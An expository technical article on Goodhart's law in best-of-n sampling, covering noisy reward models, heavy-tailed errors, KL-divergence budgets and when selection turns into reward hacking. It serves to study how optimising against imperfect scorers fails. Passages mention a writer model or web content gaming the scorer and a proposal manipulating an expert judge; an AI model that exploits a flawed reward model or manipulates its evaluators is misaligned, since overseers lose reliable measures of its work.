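# Goodhart effects when outputs are selected by a noisy score

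## Choosing by an imperfect score: the four Goodhart effects and the basic terms

Best-of-n sampling is a way of getting a better answer out of an AI model without retraining it. A language model writes, say, 100 separate answers to the same question, a second model scores each of them, and the user receives only the answer with the highest score. The price is extra computing time. The method can hold its own against more elaborate ones: OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, its early web-browsing question answerer, picking the best of 64 answers did better than reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model itself towards higher scores. (Part of the reason may be that 64 attempts get to browse many more websites than one.)

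People can't check 100 answers by hand for every question, so the scorer is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Some of its predictions are too high, and choosing the answer with the highest of 100 predictions tends to select one of those.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in the early 1970s central banks in several countries targeted quantities that had a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.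 Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The slogan covers both a central bank steering an economy and a program sorting 100 finished texts, though the two have little in common. A narrower question is what can go wrong in the second case, where the model's weights stay fixed and the program only chooses among outputs. Another is whether it helps to limit how far the chosen answers can drift from what the model normally writes.

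### True value, proxy and error

Call the thing the chooser actually cares about the true value of an answer, V. It might be whether a proof is correct, or how much a careful reader would get out of an explanation. The score that stands in for it is the proxy, U. The error X is whatever is left over:

U = V + X

The equation defines X and places no restrictions on it, so X may depend on V, the length of the answer, or anything else. People add assumptions when they claim that X has particular properties.

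The base model is the model that writes the candidates, and its output distribution (how often it would write each possible answer) is the reference point for what follows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as an algorithm that draws n answers independently from the base model, computes the proxy score of each, and returns the answer with the highest score. This changes the distribution of answers that reach the user but leaves the base model unchanged.

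Reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the standard model of such choices, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 5 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, and a score of 3.5 means nothing until someone chooses a zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the average score of the unoptimised model to zero. The choice of zero doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects, because best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*. It does matter when stating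 how large the error was.

### The four effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four mechanisms, expanding on a post Garrabrant published in December 2017. They define a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They add that the four mechanisms often occur together.

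Regressional Goodhart comes from plain noise. Suppose V and X vary independently across the model's answers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score among 100 answers then averages about 3.5. Half of that is true value and half is error, so the user gets an answer worth about 1.8. (Someone who could see V directly and pick by it would get about 2.5.) The general rule for bell curves centred on zero, which Gao and colleagues prove, is

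E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance and the left-hand side is the average true value of answers that score u. Selection works on value and noise in proportion to how much each of them varies. Khalaf and colleagues compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the item was worth. All that this effect needs is some selection and an error that differs from one answer to the next, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. It is also fairly mild. Under the assumptions just given, a higher score still means a better answer on average, and true value simply climbs more slowly than the score.

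Extremal Goodhart is a failure of the proxy in unusual territory. Say the reward model learned from answers of 50 to 300 words, among which the longer ones really were better. One of the 100 candidates runs to 3,000 words and makes the same point nine times. It gets the top score. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example too, and mention that overlong answers from optimised models were a real problem in their other experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen:

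- The proxy may be a simplification that fits well enough in the ordinary range, like a straight line drawn through the flat part of a curve.
- The relationship itself may change past some point, as when the wind gets too strong for the gauge and the readings come out systematically low.

Either way, the effect requires a region where the proxy goes wrong and enough selection to reach it. The second condition limits the effect when all the candidates come from a fixed base model. If the model writes a 3,000-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

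Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that is correlated with value but does not cause it. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. A developer notices that long answers score well and instructs the model to write longer ones. The answers get longer and score higher, but they contain no more information than before. Manheim and Garrabrant require an intervention of this kind, in which somebody changes the system instead of filtering its existing outputs. The intervention can go wrong even if the person understood the system correctly beforehand. In their example, a windmill builder's model of local wind speeds was right until the windmills slowed the wind. Gao and colleagues use the label more loosely, for a reward model that has learned to favor length, so that selecting for its score yields longer answers that are no better. Whether selection alone can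 produce causal Goodhart therefore depends partly on the definition.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. Suppose a company wants the model to recommend its product. The model searches the web before it answers, so the company fills its pages with the confident, neatly organised prose that reward models tend to score highly. Among the 100 answers, the ones that borrow from those pages then score highest. People have gamed automatic scorers in this way for years. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 US states when they wrote, that looked mainly at features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the other agent may already be pursuing its own ends, or the chooser may have created the problem by offering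 a reward. They name the second kind after the cobra bounty of colonial India, under which people supposedly bred cobras to hand them in. The agent could also be the model that writes the answers. Gao and colleagues set that possibility aside in 2022 because they considered their models not capable enough to manipulate a scorer.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not feel like something the original law was about. The second objection seems right as history, since the central banks' targets did not fail because of measurement noise. But picking the top of 100 noisy scores produces the regressional effect whether or not Goodhart had it in mind, so an account of best-of-n should include it. The piece also objects that the taxonomy defines some effects in terms of statistics but the adversarial one in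 terms of agents. That is true, and in practice it means an adversary has to work through one of the other mechanisms, for example by supplying the strange candidate that an extremal failure needs.

### KL divergence as a limit

If extremal failures live far from the base model's ordinary output, an obvious precaution is to stay close to that output. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q it is

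KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs x. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, i.e. how many times more likely an output is under the new distribution than under the base model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and the average uses the new distribution's probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

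Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say the base model writes a long answer 10% of the time and a short one 90% of the time, and selection shifts this to an even split. Long answers have become 5 times as likely and short ones 5/9 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(5/9), or about 0.51 nats. If selection goes all the way and every answer is long, it is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. If nothing changes it is zero. (Exchange P and Q in the even-split case and the result is 0.37, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense.)

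OpenAI uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place, and the example suggests why. If one answer in ten is long, sampling until a long answer turns up gives a divergence equal to the logarithm of ten. Best-of-n filters answers in a similar way, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

Developers limit the KL divergence because reward models are trained on comparisons between a particular range of answers, typically ones that the base model or a close relative wrote, and there is some reason to trust the scores within that range. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard practice in reinforcement learning is to maximise the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, which discourages the model from moving away to exploit weaknesses in the scorer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso describe a similar hope in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), that the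 reward model's errors should be small enough at low divergence to do little harm. A KL budget applies the same idea by setting a fixed upper limit on the divergence.

The formula contains only the probabilities of the outputs, not the error X. A budget therefore limits how often the chosen answers may differ from the usual ones, but not how badly those different answers are mis-scored.

### Heavy and light tails

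How bad a mis-scored answer can be depends on the tail of the error, which is how quickly very large errors become rare. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Otherwise the error is light-tailed.

Adult height has a light tail: some people are much taller than average, but nobody is three times as tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, and the richest people own many thousands of times the average. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall, but if their fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. A proxy score is also a sum of two quantities, V and X, so a chooser who sees an enormous score has to guess whether both are large or one makes up nearly all of it.

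Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a limited context length can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, the term applies when the errors get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve describes them well over the range they cover. A light tail is not a safe default assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point to earlier arguments that heavy tails are everywhere in language, networks and economics.

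### Falling short, gaining nothing, doing harm

In the example of the 100 answers, the scales are set so that the base model averages zero on both the score and the true value. The winning answer scores 3.5, but its true value might average 1.8, 0, or −1. The chooser sees 3.5 in each case. People use the same few terms (Goodharting, reward hacking) for all three cases, although the cases need different responses.

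At 1.8, selection helped, but by less than the score rose. It is sensible to keep taking the top answer but not to trust its score. At 0, the user generated 100 answers and might as well have taken the first. Kwa and colleagues describe this as "no better than not optimizing at all", and they use the term catastrophic Goodhart for the version in which the proxy score rises without limit while the expected true value is no better than the base model's. At −1, selection did harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reserves the term reward hacking for this case, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base model's behaviour, but optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base model achieves.

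Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" to mean that true value falls as selection gets stronger. If the chosen answer is worth 1.5 with 100 candidates and 1.0 with 1,000, that is overoptimization, even though the result is still better than not selecting. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking in the same way, so something can be reward hacking by their definition but not by Laidlaw's. "Strong" Goodhart also has more than one meaning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it to mean that further selection hurts, while Majka and El-Mhamdi use it to mean that true value heads for its minimum.

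One robot experiment shows several of these outcomes. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a fixed robot-control model propose up to 75 candidate movements at each decision point, and scored them with a physics simulator containing deliberate errors. Across all 60 task cases, the share of runs that finished safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. An error-free simulator raised it to 49.8%, so the errors removed nearly half of the possible gain. Some individual tasks got worse with more candidates. When the robot had to hand over a soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196 over the same range, while their reward in the error-free simulator fell from just above zero to just below it. Khattar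 and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the effect, and ran each only ten times per setting, so the results are evidence that such reversals happen, but not of how common they are.

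## Theory of noisy selection: how the tail of the error decides the result

In the earlier bell-curve example, value and error are independent and vary equally. If we draw 1,000 answers instead of 100, the top score averages about 4.6, and the answer with that score has an expected true value of about 2.3. With a million answers, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. A thousand times as much computing therefore raises the expected true value by only about one unit, but selection still improves the result.

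The even split comes from the shape of the bell curve. The log-probability of a deviation x falls as x²/2, so each further unit lowers it more than the one before. A score of 4.6 that consists entirely of error lowers the log-probability by 4.6²/2, or 10.6. A score that is half value and half error lowers it by 2 × 2.3²/2, or 5.3, which makes the even split about 200 times more likely (e^5.3). If value and error have different variances, a deviation x in either one lowers the log-probability by x² divided by twice that component's variance. The most likely split of a given score is then in proportion to the two variances, as in the formula that Gao and colleagues prove.

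For best-of-n, the same result means that the expected gain in true value equals the gain from perfect selection multiplied by the correlation between score and value. Selecting directly by value from 1,000 answers would give a gain of 3.2. When value and error have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71, so the gain is 2.3. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the correlation is 0.5, the top score rises to 6.5, and the true value of the top-scoring answer drops to 1.6.

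James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) call the gap between 4.6 and 2.3 the optimizer's curse. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, with three options that are all worth 0, and unbiased estimates with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. They recommend combining each estimate with what one knew beforehand before comparing the options. In the bell-curve example this means halving every score, so the chooser picks the same answer but expects 2.3 from it instead of 4.6. If some scores are noisier than others, the correction shrinks the noisier ones more, which can change the choice.

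To make the correction, the chooser has to know how the errors are distributed. Best-of-n selects the output with the highest score, so the far tail of the error distribution matters most, and that is where there is the least data.

### One example, three kinds of noise

Suppose the true value is either 0 or 1 at even odds, as when a model gets a hard mathematics problem wrong half the time. The score is the true value plus independent noise. A right answer with score s needed an error of s − 1, and a wrong answer with the same score needed an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right are

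p(s − 1) / p(s)

where p is the probability density of the noise. Everything depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error one unit smaller.

For normal noise with standard deviation 1 the odds come to e^(s − 1/2). At a score of 3 they are 12 to 1, and at 10 they are about 13,000 to 1. Laplace noise with scale 1 has a density proportional to e^(−|x|), which falls by the same factor with each unit. The odds are then e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, at every score above 1. Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom has a density proportional to (1 + x²/3)^(−2), which makes the odds

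((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))²

That ratio is 2.9 to 1 at a score of 3, 1.5 to 1 at 10, and 1.04 to 1 at 100. The table gives the chance that an answer is right, first at a given score and then for the winner of best-of-n.

| Noise | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 | Best of 11 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.92 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Laplace | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
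| Student-t (3 d.f.) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Under Student-t noise, a score of 100 is almost no evidence that an answer is good, because an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99. About one answer in 800 scores 10 under this noise and about one in 900,000 scores 100, while under normal noise practically no answer scores even 10. A large pool is therefore likely to contain high scores that mean very little, and best-of-n picks the highest of them.

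Gui and colleagues calculated that the best n for this example is 11. It is still 11 if the noise is three times as large. With 1 degree of freedom, which gives a much heavier tail, the best n is 5, and with 5 degrees it is between 22 and 24. So in this example the tail determines the best n, and the amount of noise mostly determines how much is gained at that n.

With Student-t noise, Smith and Winkler's correction changes which answer to choose, because the chance that an answer is right peaks at 0.76, at a score of about 2.3, and declines at higher scores. An informed chooser would take an answer with a score of 2.3 over one with a score of 100, and would never lose accuracy by drawing more candidates. Best-of-n loses accuracy because it treats the highest score as the best one.

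### Why one large error is the cheaper explanation

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems that establish a similar contrast between normal and heavy-tailed noise for whole classes of distributions. In their model, one answer is picked at random from all those that score at least t, and the threshold t is then raised. Best-of-n is similar, with the threshold near the cutoff for the top 1/n of scores. Both theorems assume that value and error are independent.

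Their Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. It makes three assumptions:

- The value V has a finite mean.
- The error X is subexponential, i.e. the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed a very high level as a single error is. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by somewhat more than a factor of t.

Then the average value of the answers above the threshold tends to the plain average E[V] as t grows, so extreme selection achieves nothing.

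The proof groups the answers above the threshold by true value, using a margin h that grows slowly with t. Values far below zero are rare and would need an even larger error. Values close to t are also too rare to matter, because V has the lighter tail. Cases where value and error are both fairly large contribute little, because two moderately unusual events are less likely than one very unusual event when tails are heavy. The remaining values are within h of zero. The error they need lies between t − h and t + h, where the tail of X is so flat that they all clear the threshold about equally often. The selected answers therefore have nearly the same mix of values as the unselected ones.

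Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t rises, as it does for a normal distribution. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected value of the selected answers then grows without limit. For any level c, answers worth less than c need an error above t − c to be selected, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for answers worth more than c + 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so the share of selected answers worth less than c tends to zero.

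*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the 2023 blog post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa that the paper grew out of, explains the difference by comparing how likely different combinations of value and error are. If a normally distributed quantity is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is also at least 5 above is under 1%. Each further standard deviation reduces the probability by a larger factor, so a high score usually combines value and error. If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), a score of 100 with 50 from each has a joint density proportional to e^(−(√50 + √50)), or about e^(−14.1). When one of them contributes all 100, the joint density is proportional to e^(−10), so this combination is much more likely. A very high score is then almost all value or almost all error, with equal probability. If the density of value falls off slightly faster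 than that of error, then in the limit error accounts for practically every extreme score.

Selection on a score with heavy-tailed error can still work if value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where both follow power laws. They find that as selection gets stronger, the correlation between score and value among the top candidates tends to 1 if value has the heavier tail, but turns negative and then fades to zero if error does. For example, if a few answers are worth a thousand times as much as the rest, selecting on a score with fairly large errors can still find them.

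El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb: it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value over all candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is much too strict as a guide to true value. In a simulation by Kwa and colleagues, true value has twice the standard deviation of the error, which makes the correlation about 0.89, so the rule would allow nothing stricter than keeping the best of two. They took the best of n for n up to 65,536, a hundred times for each setting. With normal error, true value rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose at first, then began to decline at an n of 100 to 1,000 in five of six settings and far later in the sixth. With Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance, selection never produced a noticeable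 gain. Even in the five settings where the decline came earlier, true value kept rising well beyond the rule's limit.

### The calibration curve and the three regimes

Neither theorem covers Laplace noise, because its tail shrinks by a factor of e with each unit, which is too slow for Theorem 6 and too fast for Theorem 5. Gui and colleagues close this gap with a result that covers all three rows of the table.

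They start from the calibration curve, Q(u), which is the average true value of candidates at rank u of the proxy score. Rank 0 is the lowest score the base model's answers get and rank 1 the highest, so Q(0.99) is the average value of answers at the 99th percentile. The expected value of the best-of-n answer is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor n·u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank. With one candidate it is flat. With 64 candidates, half of it lies above the 99th percentile or so. Increasing n does nothing except shift the weight towards the right-hand end of the curve, and for very large n only the end matters.

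There is a matching formula for the benefit of one more candidate:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra candidate matters only if it beats the current winner, in which case the expected value changes by the difference in Q between their ranks. The weight u^n(1 − u) is the chance that this jump passes over rank u. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. If higher-ranked answers are always at least as good, more candidates never hurt. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does too, and once an additional candidate stops helping, no later one will help. This single-peak guarantee can fail for an average over many questions, because easy and hard questions may peak at different ranks.

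None of this assumes anything about the error, but the three regimes require the true value to be bounded above and below and the error to be independent of it. Gui and colleagues define λ as the amount by which the logarithm of the error's density falls per unit of error, in the limit of very large errors.

- If λ is infinite, as with normal error, the top of the calibration curve reaches the highest possible value.
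- If λ is finite and above zero, as with Laplace error, the curve levels off at E[V·e^(λV)]/E[e^(λV)], which lies between the average and the maximum. In the worked example λ is 1 and the formula gives e/(1 + e), or 0.73.
- If λ is zero, as with Student-t, Pareto and lognormal error, the curve returns to the average value of an unselected answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found the second and third patterns in particular cases, with value uniform between 0 and 1. With exponential error, expected value reaches a plateau, and with power-law error, it rises and then returns to its starting level. In their numerical work on lognormal error, expected value rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level than before, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it must be temporary, because lognormal error satisfies the conditions of Theorem 5, which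 implies that expected value eventually returns to the average.

The regimes also differ in how fast the result changes as the number of candidates, n, grows. With an exponential tail, further candidates soon add little. With normal error, they always help, but the remaining shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of n. With Student-t error, the advantage over an unselected answer fades roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, so it fades faster when the tail is heavier (smaller ν).

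### A downturn can lie beyond the largest n tested

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, covering every combination of nine kinds of error, three distributions of true value, and six levels of correlation between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting they drew 20,000 pools of 512 candidates and tracked the true value of the winner as n grew to 512.

In the 54 settings with uniformly distributed value, neither normal nor Laplace error produced a decline. Student-t error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six correlations. Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom did not, even though the theory puts it in the same regime, because the average value of the selected outputs returns to the overall mean slowly. At n = 512 the factor n^(−1/ν) is 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, against 0.08 for 2.5. The decline will appear only at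 pool sizes larger than those simulated.

A more accurate scorer also delays the decline. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and shrank the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the loss was under 0.02, so an engineer who measured such a system would probably report that it levels off.

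Gui and colleagues prove that no best-of-n curve measured up to some pool size can rule out a later return to the average, and they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond that size. Best-of-n draws its winner mostly from the top 1/n of the ranks, so a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the calibration curve has almost no effect until n gets close to 1/δ. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score with heavy-tailed error, and the rest get scores with normal error. A pool of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing even one heavy-tailed score, so the measured curve looks just like the curve for purely normal error. But the mixture still has a heavy tail, so the whole benefit of selection disappears as n grows without limit.

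They recommend plotting how fast the scores of known wrong answers thin out, to look at the tail directly. On a logarithmic scale, the plot bends downwards for normal error, runs straight for exponential error, and flattens for heavy-tailed error. This uses the data better than extrapolating the curve, but it doesn't solve the problem, since a sample of 10,000 wrong answers will usually contain none of the one-in-a-million cases either. However, someone who tests up to n = 512 and never uses more than 512 doesn't need to know what happens at larger n.

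### Without independence

All the results about tails so far assume that the size of the error is independent of the quality of the answer. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, finds this implausible in a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy works in one domain and fails in another, and Kosoy does not expect such failures to behave like independent random noise. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, an expert who reads a research proposal normally judges it fairly, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

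Thomas and Kwa call independence between value and error a really strong assumption. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in their effects and be harder to judge, so both value and error would vary more among such plans. But very good formal proofs may still be easy to check.

There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the error is independent of the true value. If scores are unrelated to value, the error (score minus value) depends strongly on value, because value is subtracted to get it. Assuming independence therefore means assuming that every output's score is its full true value plus unrelated noise.

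When the error is independent of value, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given threshold, so the selected answers are on average no worse than the base model's unselected ones. Selection can still lose its gains, but it can make answers worse on average only if the error depends on value.

Kwa and colleagues show by a counterexample that selecting for higher scores need not raise the expected true value without limit, even if the scorer is unbiased and has light-tailed errors at every level of value. Let the true value V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise there is no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky errors, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 10 with twice the spread. Kwa and colleagues give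 the limit of the expected value as 0, but it should be 1, because normal noise within the band favors the highest values available, which are close to 1. The counterexample works with either limit. If every answer had the same noise, the expected value would grow without limit, by Theorem 6. Removing the noise from the very good and very bad answers makes the scorer more accurate but lowers the limit to 1, because the excellent answers lose the lucky errors they needed to compete for the highest scores.

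Gui and colleagues give a more general result of this kind. Suppose value is bounded and the error is normal with mean 0 at every level of value, but its standard deviation depends on the value and is largest at a single level. Then the value of the selected answer tends to that level as n grows. Bad answers may well have the noisiest scores, for example because a reward model saw few of them in training. If the noise is largest for the worst answers, best-of-n tends to select the worst answers as n grows.

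A small change to the worked example shows this. Right answers still have normal noise with standard deviation 1, but wrong answers now have normal noise with standard deviation 2. The odds that an answer with score s is right become 2·e^(s²/8 − (s−1)²/2). The probability that it is right peaks at 0.70 at a score of 1.3. It falls to 0.45 at a score of 3, which is worse than picking at random, and is practically zero at 10. This happens even though right answers still score higher on average and neither noise distribution has a heavy tail.

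Gui and colleagues simulated this effect with true values ranging from −1.73 to 1.73, averaging 0, and noise that was largest at the low end. Four of the six settings declined by n = 512. Their peaks came at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8, and the largest fall was 1.94. Since no answer is worth more than 1.73, a fall of that size must end below 0, the average for random choice. The setting with correlation 0.8 declined despite a rank accuracy of 0.83, which would look respectable in a comparison of reward models. When they made the noise largest at the high end instead, all six settings did best at n = 512.

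Requiring the error to have equal variance at every true value doesn't help either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error always has mean zero and the same variance, but its tail gets slightly thicker as the true value gets worse. The expected true value of the selected candidates then falls towards minus infinity. A developer who checked the scorer's bias and variance at every true value would not detect the problem.

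Majka and El-Mhamdi treat dependence more systematically, in two families. In the first, value and error are jointly normal with covariance c. Write a for the variance of the value and b for the variance of the error. Conditional on a score above a high threshold m, the expected value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When c = 0, the formula reduces to the variance split. If a = 2 and b = 1, value accounts for 67% of the score when value and error are uncorrelated, 62.5% when c = 0.5, and 75% when c = −0.5. A scorer that tends to underrate good answers thus yields more value per point of score, because an answer has to be very good to score highly despite being underrated. For the useless scorer, c equals −a, and the formula correctly gives zero. The correlation between score and value has the same sign as a + c, so if value and error are jointly normal, selecting harder on any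 positively correlated proxy keeps raising expected value.

In the second family, the value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be large when the value is small. Strong selection then drives the expected value to zero, its minimum. If b is now the exponent of the power law and the smallest possible error is 1, the expected value falls as m^(−(b−1)). At a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail lowers the expected value more because it makes a very large error even stronger evidence that the value is small. This is the reverse of the tail's effect when the error and the value are independent.

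Dependence between value and error can change the nature of the effect even when both are light-tailed, as the example with noisier wrong answers shows. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that it doesn't, which is right for the jointly normal case they analyze, where the error has the same spread at every value. Without independence, the weight of the tail is not enough to predict the outcome. The outcome depends on which answers can have the largest errors, and a chooser can only find that out by checking the true quality of high-scoring answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under optimisation, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed.

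### Regressional or extremal?

Under independent heavy-tailed error, selection first helps and then loses everything it gained. It isn't obvious which of the four Goodhart effects this is.

The argument for classing selection under Student-t noise as regressional Goodhart is that the mechanism is the same as under normal noise. Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect as selecting for the difference between the proxy and the goal as well as for the goal itself, and their simple model of the proxy is the goal plus normal noise. Student-t noise changes how the gain divides between value and error, but the chooser still selects on the sum of the two. Every answer gets noise from the same distribution, so the score works the same way in every region. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* accordingly presents its result as a case of regressional Goodhart.

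There is a case for classifying the worked example with Student-t noise as extremal Goodhart. Someone who had seen only scores between 0 and 2 would correctly learn that higher scores mean better answers, but above 2.3 the relationship reverses. This closely matches the description of extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fits in the ordinary range and fails beyond it. Regressional Goodhart also has a reputation for being mild, whereas in this example selection loses its entire benefit.

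The collapse is regressional if we classify it by its cause, and we should drop the idea that regressional effects are mild, because it comes from assuming that the error follows a bell curve. But "regressional" and "extremal" can also describe the same system at different levels of detail. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a 3,000-word ramble, and the reward model gives these answers wildly varying scores unrelated to their quality. Someone who reads the answers sees an extremal failure, in which the reward model fails on text unlike anything in its training data, while someone who has only the scores and the true values sees independent noise with a rare heavy-tailed component.

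The remedy depends on which answers get the wild scores. If they are a recognizable kind of answer, the chooser can filter them out or limit how far selection may move towards them. If they are ordinary-looking answers hit at random, the chooser can't detect the error from the text, but can draw fewer candidates, discount very high scores, or have a second scorer with unrelated errors check the finalists.

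## Theory of the KL budget: why a small divergence can permit unlimited error

The hope behind a KL budget is that a model close to the base model still mostly writes answers of the kind its reward model learned to judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the statistical reason for penalising divergence. (It was not the original reason. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Jaques and colleagues first proposed the penalty for text models in 2017, to preserve what a model had learned in pretraining.)

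A small KL divergence means the distribution of answers is mostly unchanged, but the average score can still change greatly because it depends on every answer, including the rarest. One answer in 100,000 can dominate the average if its score is high enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, such rare answers can raise the average score by any amount while adding almost no divergence.

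### Moving a little probability a long way

Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any budget ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P whose mean is above M and whose divergence KL(P‖Q) is below ε.

The proof constructs P directly. Let q(t) be the probability that a score from the base model exceeds t, with scores shifted so that the base model's mean is zero. For a constant c and a threshold t far above c, we multiply the probability above t by one common factor so that it adds up to c/t, and shrink the probability below t by another so that the total remains 1.

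The mean comes first. The construction moves a probability of c/t − q(t) from scores below t, which average less than zero, to scores above t, which average more than t. The mean therefore rises by at least

(c/t − q(t)) × t = c − t·q(t)

For any distribution with a finite mean, t·q(t) tends to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c minus an amount that also tends to zero.

For the divergence, the density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of t, so the formula has two terms:

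KL = (c/t) ln( (c/t) / q(t) ) + (1 − c/t) ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − q(t)) )

The second term goes to zero as t grows because both probabilities in it approach 1. The first is at most (c/t) × ln(1/q(t)). A heavy tail means that, for every positive a, q(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at), so ln(1/q(t)) is eventually less than at and the first term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, this term also goes to zero. We can therefore exceed any target M within any positive KL budget by choosing c above M and then making t large enough.

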